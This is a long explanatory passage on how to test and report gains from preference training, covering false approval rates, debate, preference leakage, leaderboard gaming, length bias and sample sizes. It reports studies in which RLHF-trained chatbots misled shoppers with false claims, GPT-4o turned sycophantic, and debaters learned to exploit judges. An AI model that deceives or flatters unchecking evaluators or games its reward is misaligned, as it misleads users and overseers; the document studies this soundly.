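Based on the figures for the general reward model, this share was about 22% before training and 35% afterwards. If the policy with 72% accuracy had the same 70.2% false approval rate, the share would be about 20%, slightly lower than before any preference training. This is only an illustration, since nobody measured false approval for that policy. But the false approval rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a high rate matters much less if the model is seldom wrong.

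### When the chatbot knows more than the evaluator

In the flawed QuALITY runs, the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping advice, the chatbot had the facts but the person judging it did not. The researchers created three fictional products at a time, with features that only the chatbot could see. A customer who needed, say, a television with 8K resolution had to ask about it and then decide whether to buy.

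The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. A larger language model played the customer and supplied all the ratings. As the first version was trained, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but the value of their decisions fell.

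Two hundred people then tried one version or the other. A decision scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
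| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people were about equally satisfied with both versions, but those advised by the first did worse, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Llama 2, an older model also trained on immediate ratings, claimed in one example that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. So a model with the correct information can still learn to mislead if the evaluator can't check its claims.

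The human participants did not try the original Llama 3, so the version trained on immediate ratings might have been no worse than the model it started from. Automatic benchmarks unrelated to shopping provide some evidence on this. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.43, and the version trained on later ratings 0.50 (higher is better). Training on immediate ratings therefore did little damage to accuracy in general, but it did not produce the improvement that better-informed feedback did.

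*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a shopping test, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to create a false impression. The figures for misleading language don't give a false approval rate, because they only describe how responses were worded, and such wording may not convince anyone.

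### Can evaluators get better help?

If the problem is that evaluators can't check what they read, one remedy is to help them check. Wen and colleagues first tried an automatic detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiments.

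Another idea is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's false claims. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI adviser argues for a single answer that is wrong about half the time. Consultancy resembles the QuALITY experiment because in both, the judge hears only the case for the answer presented.

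*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and a single adviser with 68 human judges and 121 claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. Debate raised the share of correct judgements from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, the share fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

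The consultancy results provide a measure similar to a false approval rate. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, the share of judges who believed it rose from about 39% to about 63%. Half of the judges who had started with the right answer changed their minds. The adviser was only following instructions and had not been trained to persuade people about these claims, so a false approval rate above 60% does not require preference training on the task. But judges accepted the adviser's answer more often when it was right, about 84% of the time.

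Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported similar results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and unfamiliar scientific subjects. About half of the 507 participants began with a correct general belief about the subject, and the rest began with a mistaken one. Participants who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve, the final 9-point gap between the groups is a fairer measure of the advantage than the debate group's 16-point gain. Each group was small enough that a gap of this size could be chance.

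Combining several people's judgements also improved accuracy, which reached 65.3% when Carro and colleagues took a confidence-weighted vote among people who had read the debate. Discussion after the debate did not improve it further. Of the people who had read a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. A developer could use such figures to decide which judgements are reliable enough for training.

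Debate doesn't help in every setting. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer QuALITY questions. Debate later beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. When debaters have no such extra information, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly.

The results are also less encouraging for model judges. In the 2026 study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

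*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers one explanation. Debate helped a model judge only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge still checked the arguments itself. Some judges checked less often when they had a critic to rely on. One of them, gpt-oss, verified claims in 67–82% of cases without a critic but only 16–31% with one.

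Developers can also use debate in training, so that a policy must defend its answer against a critic before it earns a reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge decides. Carro and colleagues say theirs is the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

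None of these studies gave evaluators a critic when they judged a policy's answers before and after RLHF. The human debate experiments show that an opposing argument can protect people from being misled by an adviser told to defend a wrong answer. A policy trained on human approval may make subtler errors, which a critic would have to find before it could warn evaluators.

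## What goes wrong when a model is judged by the preferences it was trained on?

An evaluation should catch the mistakes that training missed or rewarded. It does this poorly if its judges make the same mistakes as the judges in training, because a response that was wrongly rewarded will also be wrongly preferred in the evaluation. The table lists the main kinds of overlap, from closest to loosest.

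| Shared by training and evaluation | Errors the evaluation can miss |
|---|---|
| The same reward model | Anything that this one model overrates, including quirks no person shares |
| The same labellers | Habits particular to those people |
| The same written instructions | Faults that the instructions leave out or rank low |
| The same population of users | Tastes common in that group, and mistakes its members seldom notice |
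| A model judge related to the source of the training data | Style and formatting that the related models favour |

When a model's evaluation overlaps closely with its training preferences, the two often overlap in looser ways too. For example, the same labellers usually work from the same instructions, and a reward model trained on their choices learns the effects of both.

### The same reward model

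If the same reward model is used to train a policy and to judge it, a higher win rate mostly shows that training raised the policy's reward score. Overoptimisation can then go unnoticed.

The overlap is less direct in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a repair for policies already trained with RLHF. The method identifies a policy's weak responses and looks for the human comparisons that caused them. It then reduces the influence of those comparisons on the reward model and fine-tunes the policy again.

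For Reddit summaries, the researchers identified weak responses with an openly available reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. They set the cut-off score after people had sorted 50 responses into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. They also used this reward model to calculate one of the paper's two sets of win rates, and GPT-4 for the other. The policy was not trained on this model's scores, but the model's training data included the same collection of human comparisons.

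The table shows win rates against the supervised baseline on new posts, in percent. ReMax is an alternative to PPO.

| Policy | DeBERTa: before repair | DeBERTa: after | GPT-4: before repair | GPT-4: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, PPO | 65.8 | 76.8 | 70.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, PPO | 63.6 | 75.2 | 68.4 | 72.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B, ReMax | 62.7 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, ReMax | 69.6 | 77.4 | 67.9 | 78.1 |

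There is no clear sign that the overlap inflated the win rates. The average gain was 10.8 points with DeBERTa as judge and 8.1 with GPT-4, and the gain was larger with DeBERTa in three of the four cases, as would happen if a shared scorer slightly inflated the results. But in the paper's experiments on chatbot conversations, where a different reward model played the same double role, the gain was larger with GPT-4 in all four cases. The repaired policies also had higher win rates with GPT-4 than with DeBERTa when each judge directly compared summaries from before and after the repair.

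One of these direct comparisons has a separate problem, because it covers only prompts whose original responses had scored badly. A low score is partly bad luck, so a second attempt by the unrepaired policy would often score higher too. If low scores were due only to luck, a response from the lowest quarter would lose to a fresh attempt 87.5% of the time on average. The results on new posts avoid this problem.

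Neither judge's win rates show whether the summaries became more faithful. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the most important points without irrelevant details, and their prompt did not mention accuracy.

Using a reward model outside training can also make a comparison fairer. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to choose the final version of InstructGPT's supervised baseline and the examples in GPT-3's prompt. This made both baselines stronger by the standard InstructGPT was trained on, and people judged the final comparison.

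### The same labellers and instructions

To test whether InstructGPT had learned only the preferences of the labellers who trained it, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. The new labellers came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test that the original group had passed. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group did.

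The researchers also divided their original labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so about seven-eighths of the reward models' advantage over guessing carried over to new labellers.

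These tests are good evidence that the gains did not depend on a few people's quirks. They can't detect a bias that nearly everyone shares. Suppose labeller *i* rates a response as follows:

$$\text{rating}_i = q + b + e_i$$

Here *q* is the response's true quality, *b* is a bias that all the labellers share and *e* is each labeller's own error. Averaging the ratings of 100 people reduces the typical size of the individual errors to a tenth but leaves *b* unchanged. Replacing them with 100 other people who have the same bias wouldn't change *b* either.

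Such a bias can be large. The labellers in Hosking and colleagues' study, for example, missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses, and more labellers of the same kind would probably have missed them too. Agreement rates, such as the 77.3% among InstructGPT's held-out labellers and the 72.6% among its training labellers, don't reveal this bias, because labellers who make the same mistake also agree with one another.

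Written instructions can give the same bias to people who otherwise have little in common. In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiment, the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and the model learned to copy. New labellers given the same instructions would have had no more reason to object to the copying.

Developers can reduce this overlap by changing the instructions between training and evaluation, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT and for WebGPT's comparison with Reddit answers. Neither experiment had people judge the same responses under both sets of instructions, so we don't know how much the wording alone affected the results.

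### The same population of users

Public leaderboards collect votes from many more people than a labelling team has, so no single voter's habits matter much. But a company can use the same leaderboard to choose between versions of a model, gather training data and advertise the result.

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena, which surprised users who did not find it that good. The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version for human preference. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the released version.

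Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, gives an example of what this customisation could look like. When asked the time, Maverick replied with bold text, emojis and several bulleted options, but did not answer the question. Surge AI also reviewed 500 leaderboard votes and disagreed with 52% of them, though it has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are unreliable.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private models on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4. The count is approximate because it relies on the models' answers about who made them. LMArena gave companies the private scores, so a company could release whichever version had done best. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

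The highest of several versions' scores exaggerates that version's quality, even when the versions are identical, because the top score is usually the one that chance raised most. Suppose each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of *s* points. The best of two scores will be too high by 0.56*s* on average, the best of ten by 1.54*s* and the best of 27 by about 2*s*.

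To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals, each roughly 20 points either way, overlap. It is right that the gap could easily be chance, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the gap.

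The two sides disagree about the size of the benefit. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that they depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a 50% win rate to about 51.6%. It says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

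New votes correct for luck, but not for real differences in how well each version suits the voters. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may be real. LMArena considers revealing such differences a benefit of the site, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

Choosing among 27 versions of a model by users' votes resembles best-of-n sampling, with the voters in place of the reward model. If voters overrate confident or heavily formatted answers, the winning version is more likely to write that way, and new votes from the same population will confirm the choice. Willison also objects that unpublished scores hide useful evidence about how well companies are building models.

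Companies can also train on what users type into the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on three mixtures of data. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the leaderboard, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
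|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score stayed flat or fell slightly. Repeated prompts may be part of the explanation, since about 7% of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a model judge instead of human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. The MMLU result also has limited value, since fine-tuning on conversations isn't meant to add knowledge. Still, the experiment shows that a model can do much better on one kind of prompt without improving everywhere.

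The site's operators, now called Arena, have since changed some of their rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 they have marked a newly released model's score as preliminary if it relies on votes from anonymous testing, until they collect enough new votes. Their April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several versions privately. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also continues to share conversations from private tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

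Voters can also favour a familiar model when a comparison starts partway through a chat. Arena had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons this way, and in a correction in May 2026 it reported that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The users may have already liked that company's style, or the new reply may have fitted the conversation better. Arena now adjusts its scores for this. In June it launched a leaderboard for AI agents that draws on behaviour, such as whether users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt.

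### Related model judges

Using a model instead of people as the judge removes the overlap with human labellers but can introduce a new one, because the judge may favour its own responses or those of a model that learned from it.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested on a small scale whether model judges favour their own answers. Three models judged the same set of systems, comparing each system's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

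| Judge | Win rate of Claude 3 Opus | Win rate of Mistral Large | Win rate of GPT-4, June 2023 version | Win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.4% | 32.7% | 30.2% | 19.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3% | 28.2% | 20.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 45.5% | 34.3% | 28.9% |

Claude gave itself a win rate 2.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo gave it, but gave the other three systems lower win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did. Mistral gave every system a higher win rate than GPT-4 Turbo did, and its own rose the most, by 12.8 points. Both results suggest some self-preference. The preference was too small to change the ranking, and neither Claude nor Mistral judged itself better than GPT-4 Turbo.

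A judge can also favour a model that was merely trained on the judge's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate each set of answers. The three large models then judged contests between these "students".

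For each student, the researchers compared its win rate when its own teacher was the judge with its win rate when the opponent's teacher was the judge:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar{W}}{\bar{W}} \qquad \bar{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

They then averaged the result over the two students. If two evenly matched students each won 62% under their own teacher and 38% under the other, the leakage score would be 24%.

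| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama may have been biased despite their near-zero scores in the last row. The measure detects only differences between two judges, so a bias they share would cancel out.

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were older, more distantly related models. The older judges were also weaker, so they may have been less consistent in general, which would reduce any measured bias.

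Leakage was much lower with DPO, where the large models chose between pairs of responses instead of writing responses for the students to imitate. It was 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of about 53% and 47% for evenly matched students. This experiment comes closest to judging a model by the preferences it was trained on. One likely reason for the lower leakage is that imitation copies the teacher's whole way of writing, while a choice between two responses conveys much less of it.

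Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' responses, but a small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified which one had written a response 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But having one model rewrite everything also makes the responses more alike, which could explain part of the fall.

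A comparison with human judgements suggests that the bias causes mistakes. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, and asked GPT-4 to judge them. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's response more often than it wrongly rejected it, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting the judgements with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but warning the judge in its prompt did not help.

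### Correcting a judge for length

Length bias is the easiest bias to correct because length is easy to measure. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's own responses. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its normal responses was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed.

Their correction extends the regression that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries:

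$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta \ell}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's overall strength, Δℓ is how much longer its response is than the opponent's, and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off, a very long response gains little more than a long one. The coefficient φ sets the strength of the length effect, γ is the difficulty of instruction *x*, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model's chances. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

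After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF. For instance, the win rate of a DPO-trained model based on Mistral fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. This fits the idea that developers of open models had tuned them, deliberately or not, to the judge's bias towards longer answers.

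The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with LMArena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, so its rankings became closer to those of human voters, who have their own biases. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may also respond to surface features instead of factual accuracy.

The estimate is less reliable for a model that almost always writes more than its opponent. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short responses from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Without both, the regression extrapolates to lengths the model seldom uses. The correction also leaves the judge's other biases in place, though developers could add terms to the formula for biases they can measure.

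### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

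The trial could show that users liked the new version, but not whether they liked it for a good reason. User approval had become part of the reward, so a trial based on user approval was likely to miss the harm this reward encouraged. The testers could notice the change because they were judging the behaviour itself. OpenAI did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the problem.

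### When users' preferences are the right test

If a company wants to satisfy its users, their preferences are the right thing to measure. Testing a writing assistant on people with quite different tastes would show little about whether its customers will like it. Testing it with the same kind of users is also the most direct way to check that preference training did what the developers intended.

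A vote cast right after a response may not measure lasting satisfaction. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction with the model trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once people knew how their purchases had turned out.

The more common mistake is to report users' preferences as evidence of accuracy or general quality. With GPT-4o as the judge, the Cohere model trained mostly on leaderboard data drew level with Llama 3.1 8B on leaderboard prompts. That improvement could be worthwhile for people who ask such questions. But calling the model twice as good because its win rate had doubled would be misleading, as would calling it more knowledgeable when its MMLU score had not risen.

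## How should a gain from human feedback be tested and reported?

Developers should compare the RLHF-trained model with a carefully tuned supervised baseline, use prompts and evaluators not used in training, and measure preference and accuracy on the same responses. Most of this adds little to the cost of an ordinary preference test, but detecting a small change in accuracy is expensive because it can take thousands of questions.

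### Setting up the comparison

To isolate what preference training added, developers should compare the RLHF-trained model with a version of the same model fine-tuned only on examples. They should put equal effort into tuning the training time and sampling settings of both. When OpenAI's researchers did this for WebGPT, much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning disappeared. If the finished system picks the best of 64 drafts, the report should also give its result with a single draft, because part of the gain comes from extra computation.

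Developers should set aside the test prompts before training starts, keeping all the questions about one passage in either the training set or the test set. They also need a separate set of prompts for choosing among versions of the policy, since the best of several scores usually overstates how good that version is. The human evaluators should not have produced any of the training data, and any automatic scorer should be unrelated to the reward model and to any model that wrote or ranked the training responses. New evaluators can still miss the same kinds of errors as the original labellers, so developers still need to check the responses for accuracy.

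A comparison with a known answer can expose faults in a test procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which describes a method for noticing changes in a model's behaviour, includes a test on two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference. A preference test can be checked in the same way by having labellers compare pairs of responses from the baseline. The response on the left should win about half the time. If it wins 58% of the comparisons, the labellers are reacting to its position.

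### What to collect

An evaluation should record, for each pair of responses, which one people prefer and whether each is correct. If the two measures come from different prompts or settings, they can't show whether the preferred answers were the accurate ones. For example, people could prefer a model in casual conversation while its quiz score stays the same. Where possible, different people should make the two judgements, because labellers with a poor overall impression of a response may see factual errors that are not there.

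Unless an answer key exists, evaluators need the source text and enough time to check whether a response is correct. If a study is measuring how many errors users would accept, it should give evaluators the source and a realistic time limit. The report should state any time limit and how long evaluators spent.

To account for length, a report should give the raw win rate, the length-adjusted win rate and the average length of each model's responses. The adjustment can remove credit for real quality as well as for padding, so neither win rate is enough alone.

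For factual questions, the report should count right, wrong and declined answers separately. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, shows how much the handling of refusals can matter. Vals AI, a testing company, ran Claude Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, and when it refused a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given that question instead. Together the two models scored 93.18%, but the score fell to about 56% when Fable 5's refusals counted as failures. Across the company's whole index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an overall average can hide a large effect in one subject.

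Even three separate counts miss some problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may well have been right, and would then be counted simply as correct.

### A worked example

In this invented test, a policy and its supervised baseline answer the same 500 unrelated questions, and neither declines any. One new labeller compares each pair of answers. The policy wins 300 comparisons and loses 200, a win rate *p* of 60%. With *n* comparisons and no ties, the 95% interval is:

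$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{500}} = 0.60 \pm 0.043$$

A 60% win rate over 500 comparisons has a 95% confidence interval of 55.7% to 64.3%, so the preference is clear. The report should still give the number of ties, because 100 wins, 400 ties and no losses would also make 60% if each tie counts as half a win.

The answer key gives the following counts.

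| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model right | 310 | 40 |
| Tuned model wrong | 35 | 115 |

The tuned model's accuracy is 350 out of 500, or 70%, and the baseline's is 345, or 69%. Only the 75 questions on which one model was right and the other wrong affect the difference. If *b* is the number that only the tuned model answered correctly and *c* the number that only the baseline did, the difference *d* and its standard error (SE) are:

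$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - d^2}{n}}$$

Here *d* is 0.01 and the standard error is 0.0173. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval of −2.4 to 4.4 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis like this one whenever two models answer the same questions. Many questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and pairing removes that shared variation. Treating the two accuracy figures as unrelated would give a wider interval, from −4.7 to 6.7 points. An unpaired analysis would need about 2.8 times as many questions to be as precise.

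Finally, evaluators with a three-minute limit judge the answers to the 115 questions that both models got wrong. They accept 46 of the baseline's answers and 63 of the tuned model's:

$$\frac{46}{115} = 40.0\% \qquad \frac{63}{115} = 54.8\%$$

The false approval rate rises by 14.8 points. If the two sets of judgements are independent, the interval for this rise is about 2 to 28 points, which is wide because there were only 115 questions. If the same rates held for every wrong answer, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would rise from 12.4% to 16.4%, even though accuracy is slightly higher.

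These figures justify the following sentence:

> Labellers preferred the tuned model's answers to its supervised baseline's in 60% of 500 comparisons (95% interval 56% to 64%). Accuracy was 70% for the tuned model and 69% for the baseline, but the test was too small to show whether accuracy had changed (interval for the difference −2.4 to 4.4 points). Evaluators accepted 55% of the tuned model's wrong answers and 40% of the baseline's.

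These results do not show that human feedback made the model more accurate. They also do not show that accuracy stayed the same, since the interval includes a gain of four points and a loss of two. Developers who want to claim that accuracy has not fallen should decide before the test how large a loss would be acceptable. With a limit of three points, this result would pass, because the interval excludes any larger loss.

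### How many questions are enough?

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a paired test of accuracy, the number of questions is then roughly:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{D}{\delta^2}$$

*D* is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and δ is the change to detect. Halving δ quadruples the number of questions needed. The table uses the example's *D* of 0.15. For win rates, 0.25 replaces *D*, and δ is the win rate's distance from 50%.

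| Size of the effect | Questions to detect it in accuracy | Comparisons to detect it in a win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,800 | 19,600 |
| 2 points | 2,900 | 4,900 |
| 3 points | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 5 points | 470 | 780 |
| 10 points | 120 | 200 |

The invented test was more than large enough to detect a 10-point lead in preference, but it could reliably detect changes in accuracy only if they were about 5 points or more. A test sized to detect a large win rate will therefore often find no significant change in accuracy, even if there was one.

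In a similar calculation with different assumptions, Miller finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. That calculation assumes the model's expected score on each question is known exactly, but chatbots usually give different answers on different attempts, which adds noise. In another example, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 points if each model answers once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. More attempts can't remove the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. Miller also advises against reducing the randomness of the model's answers to get a steadier score, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

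Human evaluations have often been much smaller than this. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. For news summaries, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimated the chance of detecting a real difference between two systems 1 to 2 points apart on an automatic measure of overlap with the reference summary. The chance was about 20% with 100 articles and only about 50% with 500.

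*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found evidence that undersized experiments were widespread in language research, and urged researchers to calculate the sample size before an evaluation. The required sample may be unaffordable, and *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) notes that earlier work had reached this conclusion about small differences in machine translation quality. When the sample is unaffordable, a report can give the smallest change the test could have detected.

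### Several ratings of one prompt

Five people judging the same pair of summaries do not supply five independent pieces of evidence. If one summary leaves out the main point, most of them will probably notice, and their votes will reflect that one pair more than the two systems in general. With *N* ratings in all, *m* on each prompt, and a correlation of ρ between ratings of the same prompt, the equivalent number of independent ratings is:

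$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose five people rate the responses to each of 100 prompts, and ρ, the correlation between ratings of the same prompt, is 0.4. The 500 ratings then give about as much information as 192 independent ones, so the 95% interval around a 60% win rate runs from 53% to 67% instead of 56% to 64%. Adding more raters for the same 100 prompts can never give more information than 250 independent ratings would.

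Questions about the same passage cause the same problem. In Miller's example, DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the result was roughly as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. Two methods correct for this: calculating a clustered standard error, which treats each passage or prompt as a unit, and resampling whole prompts with all their ratings. Ratings from the same labeller can also form a cluster, which matters most when a few labellers do much of the work, as in the WebGPT project.

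These corrections are not routine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing (2026) found the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40–60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would widen the example's margin of error from 4.3 points to between 7 and 11, and at the upper end the 60% win rate would no longer be clearly above half. The standalone software library *evalci* (2026) already calculates paired and clustered intervals, using methods that, according to its documentation, are all decades old.

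### What reports contain now

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviewed how papers from computational linguistics conferences between 2023 and 2025 described their human evaluations. The papers often omitted important details, and the review proposes a minimum of 20 items to report, including recruitment, instructions and agreement between labellers. It also found that researchers increasingly use human ratings to check model judges, so a badly run human evaluation can distort the results of later studies that rely on the judge.

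A report should give the agreement rate measured in the evaluation itself, alongside the rate expected by chance. In the Reddit experiment, agreement was lower on the main evaluations than on comparisons of baseline summaries.

AI companies follow some of this advice in the system cards they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats length especially well. For HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, it reports each model's raw score, average answer length and length-adjusted score. The adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

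| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The length penalty reverses the order of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and removes Terra's 3.1-point lead over Sol. Because the card shows all three columns, readers who think the longer answers were more useful can ignore the penalty. The table has no uncertainty intervals, so it is hard to tell whether Astra's 1.3-point lead over Sol is due to chance.

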